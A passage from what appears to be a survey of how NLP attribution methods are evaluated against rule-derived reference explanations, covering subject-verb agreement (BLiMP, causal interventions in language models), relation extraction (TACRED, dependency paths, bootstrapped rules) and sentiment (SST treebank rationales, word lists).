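| Integrated gradients | 0.816 | 0.697 | 0.734 |

Random scores would pass in about 54% of the Transformer's cases, so the plain gradient's score of 0.551 is barely better than chance. SmoothGrad was clearly the best method for the Transformer, but integrated gradients did better on the two recurrent networks. A ranking of methods therefore may not carry over to another model, even with the same sentences and reference.

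This test is also easier to pass than the Wikipedia test, because only the nouns in the two groups count. An explanation can pass even if its highest score is on a comma. The results for wrong predictions are less certain, because the Transformer made only about 117 of them.

Ding and Koehn then checked whether explanations stayed stable when they replaced nouns with others of the same grammatical number, which should not change how a model chooses the verb. On artificial sentences, SmoothGrad passed the agreement test more often than integrated gradients for the LSTM (0.950 against 0.888), but its scores changed much more when the nouns were replaced. When the model had predicted the right grammatical number, the average correlation between scores before and after the replacement was 0.48 for SmoothGrad and 0.74 for integrated gradients. A close match with the grammatical reference therefore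 does not guarantee that an explanation is faithful.

### Five phenomena and a rule for each

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, found a way to separate grammatical number from meaning without changing the model. They asked why a model predicted "is" rather than "are", instead of just why it predicted "is". The attribution method then explains the difference between the model's scores for the two words. Anything that raises both scores equally, such as a context that calls for a form of "be", largely cancels out.

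They tested this on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. They chose 11 of its 67 sets, covering five phenomena, and wrote a rule for each phenomenon to find the word that decides which version is correct. The rules use spaCy's parses and a program that finds which words refer to the same person or thing.

| Phenomenon | Example | Rule | Reference |
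|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun agreement | Many teenagers were helping themselves / herself | words that refer to the same thing as the pronoun | teenagers |
| Argument structure | Amanda was respected by some waitresses / picture | main verb | respected |
| Determiner and noun | Phillip was lifting this mouse / mice | determiner of the noun | this |
| Negative polarity | Even these trucks have often / ever slowed | the word "even" | even |
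| Subject and verb | A sketch of lights doesn't / don't appear | subject of the verb | sketch |

Yin and Neubig used three measures of how well an explanation matches the reference. The dot product adds up the attribution scores of the reference words. "Probes needed" is the number of words that rank above the highest-ranked reference word. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by that reference word's rank. If the highest-ranked reference word is "sketch" and it has the third-highest score overall, "probes needed" is 2 and the reciprocal rank is 1/3.

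Overall, contrastive explanations matched the references better than ordinary ones, and usually better than random scores. Ordinary explanations did not always beat random scores. But the results varied widely from set to set. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank for GPT-2, an older language model with 1.5 billion parameters. "Gradient × input" multiplies the gradient by the word's embedding, and "erasure" blanks out one word at a time.

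| Typical sentence | Random | Gradient × input | Contrastive gradient × input | Erasure | Contrastive erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ... this mouse | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| ... this upset child | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| A sketch of lights doesn't | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Jeffrey hasn't | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

For phrases like "this mouse", ordinary gradient × input looks almost perfect, but when an adjective separates the two words, its score falls below the random baseline. This is probably because the method tends to give the highest score to the word just before the prediction, as Yin and Neubig observe, and in "this mouse" that word is the reference. A method can therefore score well against a correct rule because of a tendency unrelated to grammar.

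In the last row, so few words come before "hasn't" that random scores reach 0.85. Averaging such sets with harder ones makes the overall result difficult to interpret.

Yin and Neubig warn that their rules, designed for BLiMP, may not generalise to other text. One rule is doubtful on BLiMP itself. The reference explanation for "Even these trucks have often slowed" is "even", but the ungrammatical version with "ever" begins with the same word. Deleting "even" would not make "ever" acceptable, because "ever" normally requires a negative word such as "not". A model that ignored "even" could make the right choice for the right reason, and the rule would count its explanation as wrong.

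They also ran a study with ten graduate students in machine learning. The students saw the beginning of a sentence and two possible next words, and guessed which word GPT-2 gave a higher probability. Half of the word pairs came from BLiMP. The other half were pairs that GPT-2 often confuses, such as "black" and "green".

Without an explanation, the students were right 61.4% of the time. With gradient × input, they reached 64.0% for ordinary explanations and 65.6% for contrastive ones, and with erasure, 63.1% and 64.6%. The advantage of contrastive explanations was only just statistically significant. When GPT-2 had ranked the wrong word higher, accuracy was 48.3% without an explanation and 52.3% with a contrastive one, which is little better than guessing. The study gives modest support to contrastive explanations, but it does not test the rules, because the students did not mark any words.

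### How later researchers used the rules

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, applied the same rules to several more language models. They left out two of the three sets on subjects and verbs because many of the sentences begin with phrases like "Many people have". "Many" shows the number as clearly as "people" does, so a model could use either. They instead used the sentences by Linzen and colleagues, which often have a noun of the opposite number before the verb.

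They also found that the reference words contributed less when a model preferred the ungrammatical version. This suggests that the rules generally mark words that matter to the model. However, the contributions come from the attribution method that Ferrando and colleagues were proposing, so this evidence depends on that method being accurate.

Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2024) went further in *NormXLogit*, treating a match with the reference as evidence of both plausibility and faithfulness. They argue that BLiMP gives a strong reason to expect a particular word to drive the prediction, but acknowledge that no definitive gold standard exists for what happens inside a model.

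One of their results shows why a match with the references is not enough. Their method can score the input words for any word in the vocabulary, not just the one the model should predict. When they scored the input words for "plural", the result matched the references better than any of the actual explanations did. They suggest this is because the sentences are about number. If so, a method can do well by detecting words that carry number, without explaining the model's choice of verb.

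### What a low score can mean

Ding and Koehn describe a sentence beginning "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery", for which the model correctly predicted a singular verb. The rule correctly identifies "fact" as the subject, but all three attribution methods gave the highest score to the other singular noun, "recovery". The methods may have wrongly favored "recovery" because it is close to the verb, or the model may really have relied on it and been right by luck. Agreement between the methods doesn't show which explanation is correct, because all three use gradients and could share the same fault.

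There is some reason to suspect the models. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) examined the errors that language models make in agreement. It suggests that models may follow more specific patterns or surface cues instead of a general rule about subjects and verbs. To find out which explanation applies, a researcher has to change something and observe the effect on the verb. (Another option is to train a model on data with a planted cue, so that the right explanation is known in advance.)

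### Changing the model's internals

In 2026, several groups directly tested whether language models use the subject when predicting the verb. The most detailed test is by Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They studied Pythia-1b, a language model with about a billion parameters, using pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". They traced most of the agreement signal to 18 neurons and one attention head, a component that carries information from one word position to another. Ten of the neurons act at the subject and eight at the position where the model predicts the verb.

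Their main measure is the difference between the log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect verb forms, which averaged 3.48 in the unchanged model. They first replaced the activity of these components with its average over many sentences, and the difference fell to 0.76. The components were therefore 78% necessary:

(3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 ≈ 0.78

They then replaced the activity with its values from the other sentence in the pair. A complete switch to the other verb form would have given −3.48, and the actual result was −2.29. The components were therefore 83% sufficient:

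(3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) ≈ 0.83

The results were similar for 80 pairs based on Wikipedia text, at 73% and 82%. This is good evidence that the rule marks the right word for this model and these kinds of sentences. The model's remaining errors involved a noun between the subject and verb that differed in number from the subject.

Other experiments point the same way:

- *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) identified an internal feature of the much smaller Pythia-70m that appears on plural nouns for people and animals. Removing it from the subject, or adding it to subjects that lack it, shifted the number of the verb.
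- *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) replaced the model's activity at the misleading noun between subject and verb. This changed the preference for the correct verb form very little throughout training.
- *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* blocked the single connection through which a small network's attention could pass information from the subject to the verb. Accuracy fell from over 99% to about 50% in three of four training runs.

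The four networks in the last experiment had the same design and almost the same accuracy, but one did not depend on that connection in the same way as the others, so similar accuracy does not show that two models work alike.

Where researchers intervene also matters. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, studied six models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. In each, a single direction in the internal representation of the last word controlled the verb's number, and reversing it reversed the choice of verb. This shows that the models represent number in a simple way just before they predict the verb, but not whether the information came from the subject, a word like "many" or the nearest noun.

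Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, traced information about the subject's number through four models in sentences such as "The man near the cabinet is". In the early layers, they could change the verb by intervening at "man". In later layers, the position where this worked moved through "near" to "the cabinet". By then, the model's representation of "cabinet" contains information about the number of "man".

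This is a problem for attribution methods that score words by their representations in late layers, as the method of Abbasi and colleagues does. Such a method could correctly find the information at the position of "cabinet" but wrongly report "cabinet" as the reason for the verb. The rule would rightly mark this as an error.

### A simpler check

Only the subject changes in the pairs that Yao and colleagues used, so a model that gets both verbs right must have used the subject. Showing this requires no access to the model's internals. Most BLiMP pairs do not provide the same proof, because the deciding word stays the same and only the word to be predicted changes.

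A researcher could check a grammatical reference by editing each test sentence twice. In "the link provided by the editor above", changing "link" to "links" should switch the model's preference from "encourages" to "encourage", while changing "editor" to "editors" should not affect it. If the model passes both checks, "link" is the right reference for this sentence, and an attribution method that ranks "editor" higher is wrong. If changing "link" has no effect, the researcher can check the parse. An incorrect parse means the rule picked the wrong word, while a correct one suggests the model relied on something else.

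The check works poorly when several words show the subject's number. Changing "many people have" to "many person have" makes the sentence ungrammatical, and the model might still predict "have" because of "many". It is best to leave such sentences out, as Ferrando and colleagues did. The probability of the original verb can also fall without changing the model's prediction, so it is better to record the change in probability than only the predicted verb.

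Keeping only the sentences that pass would give a reliable way to compare attribution methods but make the test less representative, because it would exclude the sentences in which the model relies on the wrong word. An attribution method that works well on ordinary sentences may still fail on the excluded ones.

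## Relation extraction: dependency patterns that cover only some sentences

The agreement rule can mark a word in every test sentence, because each one has a subject. Rules for relation extraction can be just as precise when they apply, but most sentences fit none of them. The task is to decide which relation from a fixed list, if any, a sentence expresses between two named entities, such as a person and a city. TACRED, a widely used dataset, has more than 106,000 pairs of entities, 41 relations and a "no relation" label. The model is given the two names, so an explanation consists of the other words that show how they are related.

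### The path between two names

Zhang, Qi and Manning (2018), in *Graph Convolution over Pruned Dependency Trees Improves Relation Extraction*, discuss a TACRED sentence that begins "Benoit B. Mandelbrot, a maverick mathematician", describes his work at length and ends "died Thursday in Cambridge, Mass." The relation is city of death. Although 24 words separate "Mandelbrot" from "Cambridge", the shortest path between them in the dependency parse contains only one word, "died". "Mandelbrot" is the subject of "died" and "Cambridge" is one of its oblique nominals, while the long description attaches to "Mandelbrot" and is not on the path.

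Bunescu and Mooney (2005), in *A Shortest Path Dependency Kernel for Relation Extraction*, proposed that nearly all the evidence a parse offers about a relation lies on the shortest dependency path between the two names. If both names are arguments of the same predicate, the path passes through that predicate. If they belong to different predicates that share an argument, it passes through the shared argument. In "Protesters seized several pumping stations, holding 127 Shell workers hostage", the path from "workers" to "stations" runs through "holding", "protesters" and "seized". Together these words suggest that the workers are at the stations.

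Bunescu and Mooney tested the idea on five general relations in a newspaper corpus. A classifier that compared sentences by their shortest paths reached an F1 of 52.5%, while an earlier method that used a larger part of the tree reached 45.8%. The path is therefore useful to a classifier, but nobody compared its words with words that people had marked.

### What the path leaves out

Negation is the most serious omission. In a sentence stating that "he was not a relative of Mike Cane", the path from "he" to "Mike Cane" contains only "relative". "Not" depends on "relative" but is off the path, so the explanation suggests a family relation that the sentence denies. Bunescu and Mooney handled this by marking the verb as negative in sentences such as "He never went to Paris".

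The dependency path between two words can also miss an essential verb. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a woman who "was diagnosed with cancer last year, and succumbed this June". The path from "she" to "cancer" includes "diagnosed" but not "succumbed", the verb that indicates cancer killed her.

They tried three models, and all three did better on the path plus the words attached to it than on the path alone or on larger parts of the tree. The attached words include "not" and "succumbed". But input that helps a model classify is not always a good explanation. In the Mandelbrot sentence, the attached words include "Thursday" and "mathematician", neither of which shows where he died.

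Sometimes the path has no words. In "Industrial Policy Department of the National Development and Reform Commission", Universal Dependencies attaches "Commission" directly to "Department" and hangs "of" from "Commission". The preposition is the best evidence that one body is part of the other, but it would be on the path only in trees like those that Bunescu and Mooney used. A path-based reference explanation, like the chatbot rule's output, therefore depends on the annotation scheme as well as on the parser's accuracy.

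### A model trained on rule-made explanations

*It Takes Two Flints to Make a Fire* (Tang and Surdeanu, 2022) uses stricter rules, which require particular words as well as a particular structure, and applies them to TACRED and the smaller CoNLL04 dataset.

Their surface rules match sequences of words. One matches a person's name followed by "was born in" and, possibly after other words, a city, and marks "was", "born" and "in". Their syntactic rules match a trigger word with the right grammatical links to both names. One rule for employment matches forms of "work", "write", "play", "consult" or "serve", with a person as the subject and an organisation attached as a modifier. It marks only the trigger, so in a sentence about a scientist "working at IBM" the reference explanation is "working".

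A rule supplies an explanation only if it also predicts the correct relation, whereas the chatbot rule ignores the label.

Tang and Surdeanu trained two classifiers together on top of SpanBERT, a pretrained neural network. The explanation classifier decides which words matter, and the relation classifier uses those words and the two names to predict the relation. (A third classifier decides whether there is any relation.) Training begins with the sentences that the rules match. For the remaining sentences, the system has to find its own explanations:

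1. The explanation classifier scores every word. The system marks words above an upper threshold, for example 0.8, and rejects those below a lower one, for example 0.2.
2. For words in between, it tries both options. If "born" scores 0.86 and "in" scores 0.25, the candidates are "born" and "born in".
3. It keeps the candidate that gives the correct relation the highest probability. If "born" gives 0.8 and "born in" gives 0.5, "born" becomes the explanation to learn from.

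The relation classifier did slightly better than SpanBERT alone on TACRED, with an F1 of 70.5% against 70.1%, and clearly better on CoNLL04, with 79.5% against 75.8%.

Tang and Surdeanu go too far when they argue that the explanations are faithful by design because the relation classifier receives only the marked words. It receives SpanBERT's representations of those words, which SpanBERT computes from the whole sentence. The representation of "of" may therefore contain information from unmarked words, just as a language model's representation of "cabinet" can indicate whether an earlier subject was singular or plural.

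### Why a high score on matched sentences is not enough

The rules match 20.7% of the positive training examples (those with a relation) in TACRED and 24.2% in CoNLL04. On the test sets, they match 23.9% and 20.9%, respectively. Tang and Surdeanu used the matched test examples to score explanations automatically. Their model reached a Token F1 of 0.958 on TACRED and 0.995 on CoNLL04.

The evaluation is circular because the same rules supplied the training explanations, and Tang and Surdeanu acknowledge that the result is unsurprising. They also trained versions with fewer rules. With about one rule per relation, the model's explanation score on TACRED was only 0.750, but its relation F1 was 69.2%, close to the 71.1% it reached with all the rules in the same experiment. The additional rules mostly taught the model to mark the same words as the rules.

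Selection bias is a separate problem. The matched fifth of the data contains only sentences that fit a pattern somebody had already thought of, and such sentences tend to be simple. Marking every word between the two names, which requires no model, scored 0.782 on the matched TACRED examples.

In "John was born in London", the surface rule marks exactly the words between the names, so marking them all gives a Token F1 of 1. In the Mandelbrot sentence, marking all 24 words between the names when the reference is "died" gives a precision of 1/24 and a Token F1 of 0.08. If a test set contains mostly sentences like the first, we can learn little from its scores about sentences like the second.

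People also leave many relations unexplained. In *Dialogue-Based Relation Extraction*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2020) annotated dialogues from the television series *Friends*. For each relation, they marked the shortest text that most clearly expressed it, if any. They found such text for only 49.6% of relations. The share was 86.7% for spouses, 0.5% for titles and zero for ages. In some sentences the two names and their positions are enough evidence, so the correct explanation may be empty. A rule also finds no match when it doesn't cover a sentence's wording, so a missing match doesn't show that the correct explanation is empty.

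### The human check on unmatched sentences

Tang and Surdeanu also tested their model on sentences that no rule matched. They sampled 100 from TACRED and 60 from CoNLL04 in which the model had predicted a relation, including both correct and incorrect predictions. The two researchers independently marked the smallest set of words that explained the given relation, without seeing any algorithm's output. A word belonged in the set if replacing it would change the relation. For example, if "moved to" replaces "born in", the sentence no longer states a birthplace.

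Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.70. Some differences were mistakes, and others came from choosing between equally good options, such as "CEO" or "president" for a top employee who is both.

The table shows Token F1 for the automatic test and the human check. CXPlain estimates how much hiding each word would change the output. Greedy adding starts with no words and repeatedly adds the most helpful one until the model's confidence stops rising. SHAP is similar to LIME but weights the altered copies of the text differently.

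| | TACRED, matched, against rules | TACRED, unmatched, against people | CoNLL04, matched, against rules | CoNLL04, unmatched, against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and Surdeanu's model | 0.958 | 0.621 | 0.995 | 0.590 |
| CXPlain | 0.536 | 0.365 | 0.500 | 0.278 |
| Greedy adding | 0.408 | 0.302 | 0.296 | 0.322 |
| LIME | 0.325 | 0.181 | 0.685 | 0.301 |
| SHAP | 0.313 | 0.168 | 0.349 | 0.233 |
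| Attention weights | 0.303 | 0.265 | 0.694 | 0.389 |
| Gradient | 0.302 | 0.234 | 0.424 | 0.244 |

The model's score fell by about a third on TACRED but stayed well above the other methods' scores. The model had learned something from the rules that carried over to other wordings. The human scores are somewhat inflated because Tang and Surdeanu used whichever annotator's marks gave the higher result.

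Selection bias may not explain the whole fall, because the second test used both different sentences and a different kind of reference. The other methods had not learned from the rules, and on TACRED their scores also fell, by between 12% and 46%. Part of their fall occurred because the automatic test had let them pick exactly as many words as the rule had marked. To separate the effects, people would have to mark some of the matched sentences too. It would also help to know how well marking all the words between the names does on the unmatched sentences.

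The rules worked reasonably well for choosing among the six other methods. CXPlain came first on TACRED and attention weights came first on CoNLL04, whether the reference came from rules or people. The lower ranks were less reliable. On CoNLL04, greedy adding came last of the six with the rule-based reference but second with the human one.

The rules also affected how many words the model marked in sentences that no rule matched. TACRED's rules often mark several words, and the model learned to mark too many. CoNLL04's rules usually mark one word, and the model sometimes marked one when none was necessary. The model also failed on the original version of the sentence about Mike Cane, predicting a family relation and marking neither "not" nor "relative".

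### Widening the coverage

The simplest way to match more sentences is to accept more words. *Bootstrapping Relation Extractors using Syntactic Search by Examples* (2021) adds "established", "opened", "starts" and "shapes" to "founded" in its list of triggers for founding a company. People can open or shape an organisation that someone else founded, so the longer list will probably produce more false matches.

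Word lists without grammatical conditions can cover far more sentences. *Exploring Distantly-Labeled Rationales in Neural Network Models* (2021) used trigger words to annotate ACE-2005, a dataset for the related task of detecting events. This marked at least one word in 88.7% of training sentences, but an average of 4.66 words per sentence, which suggests many were not essential.

Tang and Surdeanu (2023), in *Bootstrapping Neural Relation and Explanation Classifiers*, use their model to generate new rules. Each rule consists of the words the model marked and the shortest paths from those words to the two names. The system discards rules that are right less than half the time on a small validation set, applies the rest to unlabelled sentences and trains again on the results. After four rounds, it found 45% of the relations in the TACRED test set, up from 24% with the original rules, while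 precision fell from 86% to 67%.

These figures measure how well the system finds relations, not whether it marks the right words. One new rule links a person to a title through a comma and "a", as in "Sean Parker, a 17-year-old student". It was right in 102 of 120 matches, so it is good at finding titles, but ", a" would puzzle most readers as an explanation.

Such words may still be good enough for training. In *Are Triggers Needed for Document-Level Event Extraction?*, Shaar, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared triggers marked by people with triggers from a language model, keyword lists and random selection. They found that cheaper automatic triggers could be an alternative to human ones. Even random triggers helped language models that learned the task from examples in a prompt.

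### Rules from explanations in plain language

People can explain a few examples in ordinary sentences instead of writing rules or marking words. *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* (Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues, 2018) presents BabbleLabble, a system that turns such explanations into labelling rules. For a sentence about a woman whose husband had died, one explanation was that the label is true "because the phrase 'her husband' is within three words of person 2".

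A semantic parser, which translates sentences into small programs, produces several possible rules from each explanation. The parser is crude, and most of its rules are wrong. When the task was to identify married couples, 30 explanations gave 156 rules, of which 10% were correct translations. The system then discards any rule that gives the wrong label to the example it came from, gives every example the same label, or duplicates another rule. This left 19 rules, 84% of them correct.

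Each remaining rule votes for or against the relation, or abstains, on each of thousands of unlabelled sentences. The system estimates the rules' reliability from how often they agree, combines their votes and trains a classifier on the resulting labels.

Hancock and colleagues compared 30 explanations with ordinary labels on three tasks. They report that 30 explanations took as long to collect as 60 labels, and the estimates in the last column use this ratio.

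| Task | F1 with 30 explanations | Labels needed for a similar F1 | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married couples | 50.1% | 3,000–10,000 | at least 50-fold |
| Chemicals that cause diseases | 42.3% | 1,000–3,000 | at least 17-fold |
| Proteins affected by kinases (a type of enzyme) | 47.3% | 150–300 | at least 2.5-fold |

Hancock and colleagues describe the method as 5 to 100 times faster, but this is based on the number of inputs, and each explanation takes twice as long as a label. The comparison also excludes the 500 explanations they collected to design the parser's grammar and the roughly 800 to 2,800 labelled examples per task they used to tune the classifiers. For the disease task, someone translated existing computer code into English instead of writing new explanations. Ordinary training performed better when it had enough labels, reaching an F1 of 57.6% with 1,000 labels on the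 protein task.

BabbleLabble produces relation labels, not reference explanations. A researcher could create reference explanations by marking the words that a rule mentions, such as "her husband". But some rules have no words to mark because they refer to distance or to the absence of words such as "married" and "spouse".

A rule can also label well without expressing the annotator's reason. One annotator's explanation was that "husband" came right before the first person's name. The rule that translated this correctly was accurate only 13.6% of the time, while a mistranslation that looked before the second person's name was accurate 66.2% of the time. A parser that translated every explanation correctly would have raised the average F1 only from 46.6% to 46.8%.

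### From fixed rules to language models

Later systems rely less on exact wording. Tang and Surdeanu (2023) compare their method with two such systems on TACRED. One uses templates such as "{person} was born in {city}" and asks a language model whether the sentence implies the completed template. The other, PRBoost, has a language model propose rules and a human expert filter them. The templates scored 53.7% F1, PRBoost scored 48.1%, and Tang and Surdeanu's method scored 54.0%.

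In *The Answer Lies Within*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) train a language model to decide whether a sentence expresses the same relation as one example, and to write out its reasoning. The model receives a reward for correct answers and an extra reward if its explanation contains phrases from a dictionary, such as "enroll" and "attend" for schools attended. The dictionary needs no human annotation, because its phrases come from the names of the relations and from explanations the model gave for correct answers before this training.

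On a version of TACRED with one example per relation, the best model reached an F1 of 37.3%, compared with 24.5% for an earlier system that combined rules with a neural classifier. On NYT29, another dataset, the best F1 was 48.1%, compared with 16.8%. Two annotators rated explanations on a three-point scale, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.69. Training improved the ratings by up to 54%.

Part of that improvement may be circular, because one of the three points was for matching the dataset's relation label, and the dictionary rewards the model for using words from that label. Unlike Tang and Surdeanu's rules, the dictionary can score an explanation even when the sentence fits no known pattern, because it has phrases for every relation in the training data. But it checks only whether the explanation contains a suitable phrase, not whether the sentence does.

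## Sentiment: reference explanations from treebank labels and word lists

Rules for relation extraction mark sensible words but match few sentences. In sentiment classification, by contrast, a rule could mark words in almost every review, but the main predicate and its arguments often don't show whether the reviewer liked the film.

Under Universal Dependencies, the root of "The film is not remotely funny" is "funny", its subject is "film", and "not" and "remotely" are modifiers. The chatbot rule would output "film funny", which looks like praise. Even if the rule also collected modifiers, its last step would delete "not", because that step removes stop words and "not" is on NLTK's list of them.

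One review in SST calls a film "a dreary rip-off of Goodfellas" and later "muddled" and "offensive". The chatbot rule would keep the root, "rip-off", and drop all three adjectives. A reader could still guess that the review is negative, but the explanation would leave out most of the evidence.

### From rated phrases to marked words

SST is better suited to a rule. Each extract comes with a tree that combines words into progressively longer phrases, and people rated the sentiment of every word and phrase from −2 (very negative) to +2 (very positive). Carton and colleagues turned these ratings into rationales with a simple algorithm. It goes through the tree level by level from the top and keeps a phrase if its sentiment is stronger than that of anything inside it. They reason that no part of such a phrase can explain its sentiment alone.

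The ratings in this example are invented. "Funny" has a rating of +1 and the other words have 0.

| Phrase | Rating | Strongest rating inside it, ignoring the sign | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the film is not remotely funny | −2 | 2 | no |
| the film | 0 | 0 | no |
| is not remotely funny | −2 | 2 | no |
| not remotely funny | −2 | 1 | yes |
| remotely funny | +1 | 1 | no |

The rationale is "not remotely funny", which includes the negation and leaves out the subject.

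Read literally, the published description would keep every word in the sentence, because a single word contains no smaller phrases. The actual rationales cover only 34.6% of the words in SST on average, so the program must at least skip neutral words.

Small changes in the ratings can greatly change the rationale. If people had rated the two shorter negative phrases −1 and only the whole sentence −2, the algorithm would mark all six words. If they had rated the whole sentence −1 too, no phrase would have a stronger rating than "funny", and the algorithm would mark only that word. The rationale for a negative label would then be a positive word, because the algorithm compares the strength of the ratings and ignores whether they are positive or negative.

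People made all the sentiment judgements here, and only the step from ratings to rationale is automatic. The algorithm saves work on SST because the ratings already existed. Rating a new dataset would probably take longer than marking rationales, because a sentence of 19 words has 37 words and phrases to rate if every phrase splits into two parts.

The result is still a silver standard, since the raters judged how positive or negative a phrase was and nobody marked the reasons for a review's label. Their ratings lead to comprehensive rationales because the algorithm keeps every phrase that is stronger than its parts.

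Annotators marked a similar share of words in the SST-2 studies by Jakobsen and colleagues and by Chiang and Lee, but they may not have chosen the same words. Joshi and colleagues had workers mark rationales in 200 SST sentences, which would allow a direct test, but they do not report one.

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) applied the algorithm to SST in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* and report that the rationales cover 46% of the input, well above the original 34.6%. Part of the difference may come from counting word pieces instead of words. Their program may also handle ties or single words differently, but their description is too short to tell.

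### Marking the words on a list

Reference explanations can also be made from a word list, without parse trees or ratings of the sentences themselves. Joshi and colleagues combined two published lists, AFINN and SenticNet, into one with about 170,000 words and phrases. They removed 136 entries that were positive in one list and negative in the other. Their rule marks every listed word in a review. It found at least one such word in 93% of the SST training sentences.

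The word-list rule ignores the label and the rest of the sentence. In "not remotely funny", it would mark "funny" but miss the negation unless the list also included "not". It also counts a positive word in a negative review as a reason for the negative label.

Adding negations to the list would solve only part of the problem. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) discuss a review containing the words "used to be my favorite". "Favorite" is positive, but "used to be" reverses its effect, even though none of those three words is negative alone. They also point out that many researchers have scored attribution methods against SST's ratings of single words. Those ratings have the same weakness as a word list, although the treebank also contains ratings of longer phrases.

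### Words that people highlight in context

In *Does BERT Learn as Humans Perceive?*, Hayati, Kang and Ungar (2021) recruited 622 workers to judge 500 texts for politeness, sentiment, offensiveness and five emotions. Workers who thought a text had one of these styles highlighted the words that gave that impression. Three workers judged each combination of text and style. Average agreement was 73.2% on the style but only 27.7% on the words.

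Earlier researchers had built word lists from hand-picked seed words or thesauri, without showing annotators the full text. Hayati and colleagues contrasted their approach with these lists but did not measure how much the chosen words differed. They compared the highlights with the words that most influenced BERT's predictions, as measured by a variant of integrated gradients. The correlation was 0.27 for sentiment and 0.29 for joy. BERT gave more weight to words about the topic, such as "movies" and "baseball" for joy.

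In one example, people perceived "charming" as a sign of offensiveness, possibly because the writer was being sarcastic. Fixed lists of sentiment words can miss this use because they would normally count "charming" as positive wherever it appears.

They also made word lists from the highlights and from BERT's scores, and assigned a style to any text that contained at least one of the top words. The lists from highlights worked better than BERT's for most styles but worse for some, including negative sentiment. People had consistently highlighted swear words as negative, but such words are rare in the film reviews used for that test. So even a list of words that people highlighted in context may work badly on another kind of text.

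*StyLEx* (2022) compares a newer model's explanations with both these highlights and dictionaries compiled by experts. The explanations' correlation with the highlights was 0.61 for sentiment and 0.20 for fear. The paper warns that the dictionaries may come from a different domain than the texts. Neither study directly compares people's highlights with a published list, so it is unclear how often the two disagree.

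### Training on the two kinds of rationale

Joshi and colleagues tested whether word lists could replace sentence-specific rationales in training. They trained BigBird, a pretrained neural network, on SST and penalised it when its attribution scores differed from the rationale. Some models learned from the word list and others from sentence-specific rationales.

They describe sentence-specific rationales in general as words that people mark in each text, but their rationales for SST almost certainly came from the treebank algorithm. They cite Carton and colleagues as a source for the dataset. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) state that they used that algorithm in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, a follow-up with a similar set-up.

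The experiment therefore compares two automatic methods, one based on people's ratings of phrases in these sentences and the other on a general word list. It can show whether the word list is as useful in training as the treebank rationales, but not whether it is as useful as words that annotators mark.

The table gives accuracy on SST and on three datasets not used in training: Amazon (product reviews), Yelp (restaurant reviews), and Movies (longer film reviews). The penalty was the mean absolute difference between the scores and the rationale.

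| Attribution method and rationale | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 94.22% | 90.72% | 92.07% | 89.83% |
| Gradient × input, treebank | 94.11% | 92.02% | 94.55% | 95.50% |
| Gradient × input, word list | 94.53% | 92.02% | 94.10% | 95.83% |
| Attention, treebank | 93.89% | 92.18% | 94.75% | 96.17% |
| Attention, word list | 94.42% | 91.73% | 94.65% | 94.33% |

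Both kinds of rationale had little effect on SST itself but raised accuracy on the other datasets by similar amounts. Joshi and colleagues suggest that word lists do well because they contain general knowledge about sentiment rather than details specific to SST. But each figure is an average of only three training runs and, as with the chatbot rule, there were no control models trained on random words.

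The results for a third attribution method, UNIREX, are unclear. Two published tables give the same Amazon and Yelp accuracies for it, but one table lists them under the word list and the other under sentence-specific rationales.

### Altered reviews and artificial sentences

Joshi and colleagues also tested the models on contrast sets, which pair IMDb film reviews with versions that people edited to change their meaning. A model passes if it classifies both versions correctly. With gradient × input and the same penalty as before, the pass rate was 73.9% without rationales, 81.5% with treebank rationales and 83.5% with the word list.

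The word list's advantage here is doubtful because some of the published figures can't be right. With attention and another penalty, Huber loss, the word-list models classified 91.12% of the original reviews and 91.94% of the edited ones correctly. If each review has one edited version, both must be correct in at least 83.06% of pairs:

91.12 + 91.94 − 100 = 83.06

The published pass rate is 79.58%. Gradient × input with Huber loss has the same problem. Several word-list results also have the same average and standard deviation as another model's results, which suggests copying errors.

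Word lists did worse than treebank labels on functional tests, which use artificial sentences to check specific abilities, such as handling typing errors or negation. Joshi and colleagues tried six combinations of attribution method and penalty. With treebank rationales, three had a lower average failure rate than the model without rationales, but only one did with the word list.

One might expect the word list's blindness to negation to cause these failures, but the detailed results don't support this. In one test, a change in the logic of a sentence turned its sentiment from negative to positive. Failure rates for models using gradient × input were:

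| | Mean absolute difference | Huber loss |
|---|---|---|
| Treebank rationales | 41.6% | 59.1% |
| Word list | 40.9% | 31.5% |

Without rationales, the failure rate was 59.7%. The word list was no worse than the treebank rationales, and with Huber loss it was much better, though the standard deviations range from 9 to 21 points. A model trained with a word list is still given the correct label of every sentence, so it can learn what "not" does even if the list never marks it.

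### Better accuracy without relying on the marked words

If training on rationales improves accuracy, that may not mean the model now relies on the right words. Ferreira and colleagues tested this kind of training with 15 runs per method instead of three, and found much smaller benefits than in the earlier experiment. On Movies, gradient × input raised F1 by only 0.1 points, whereas it had raised accuracy by 5.7 points in the earlier study. Attention raised F1 by 2.1 points. Much of the average improvement came from fewer runs going badly wrong.

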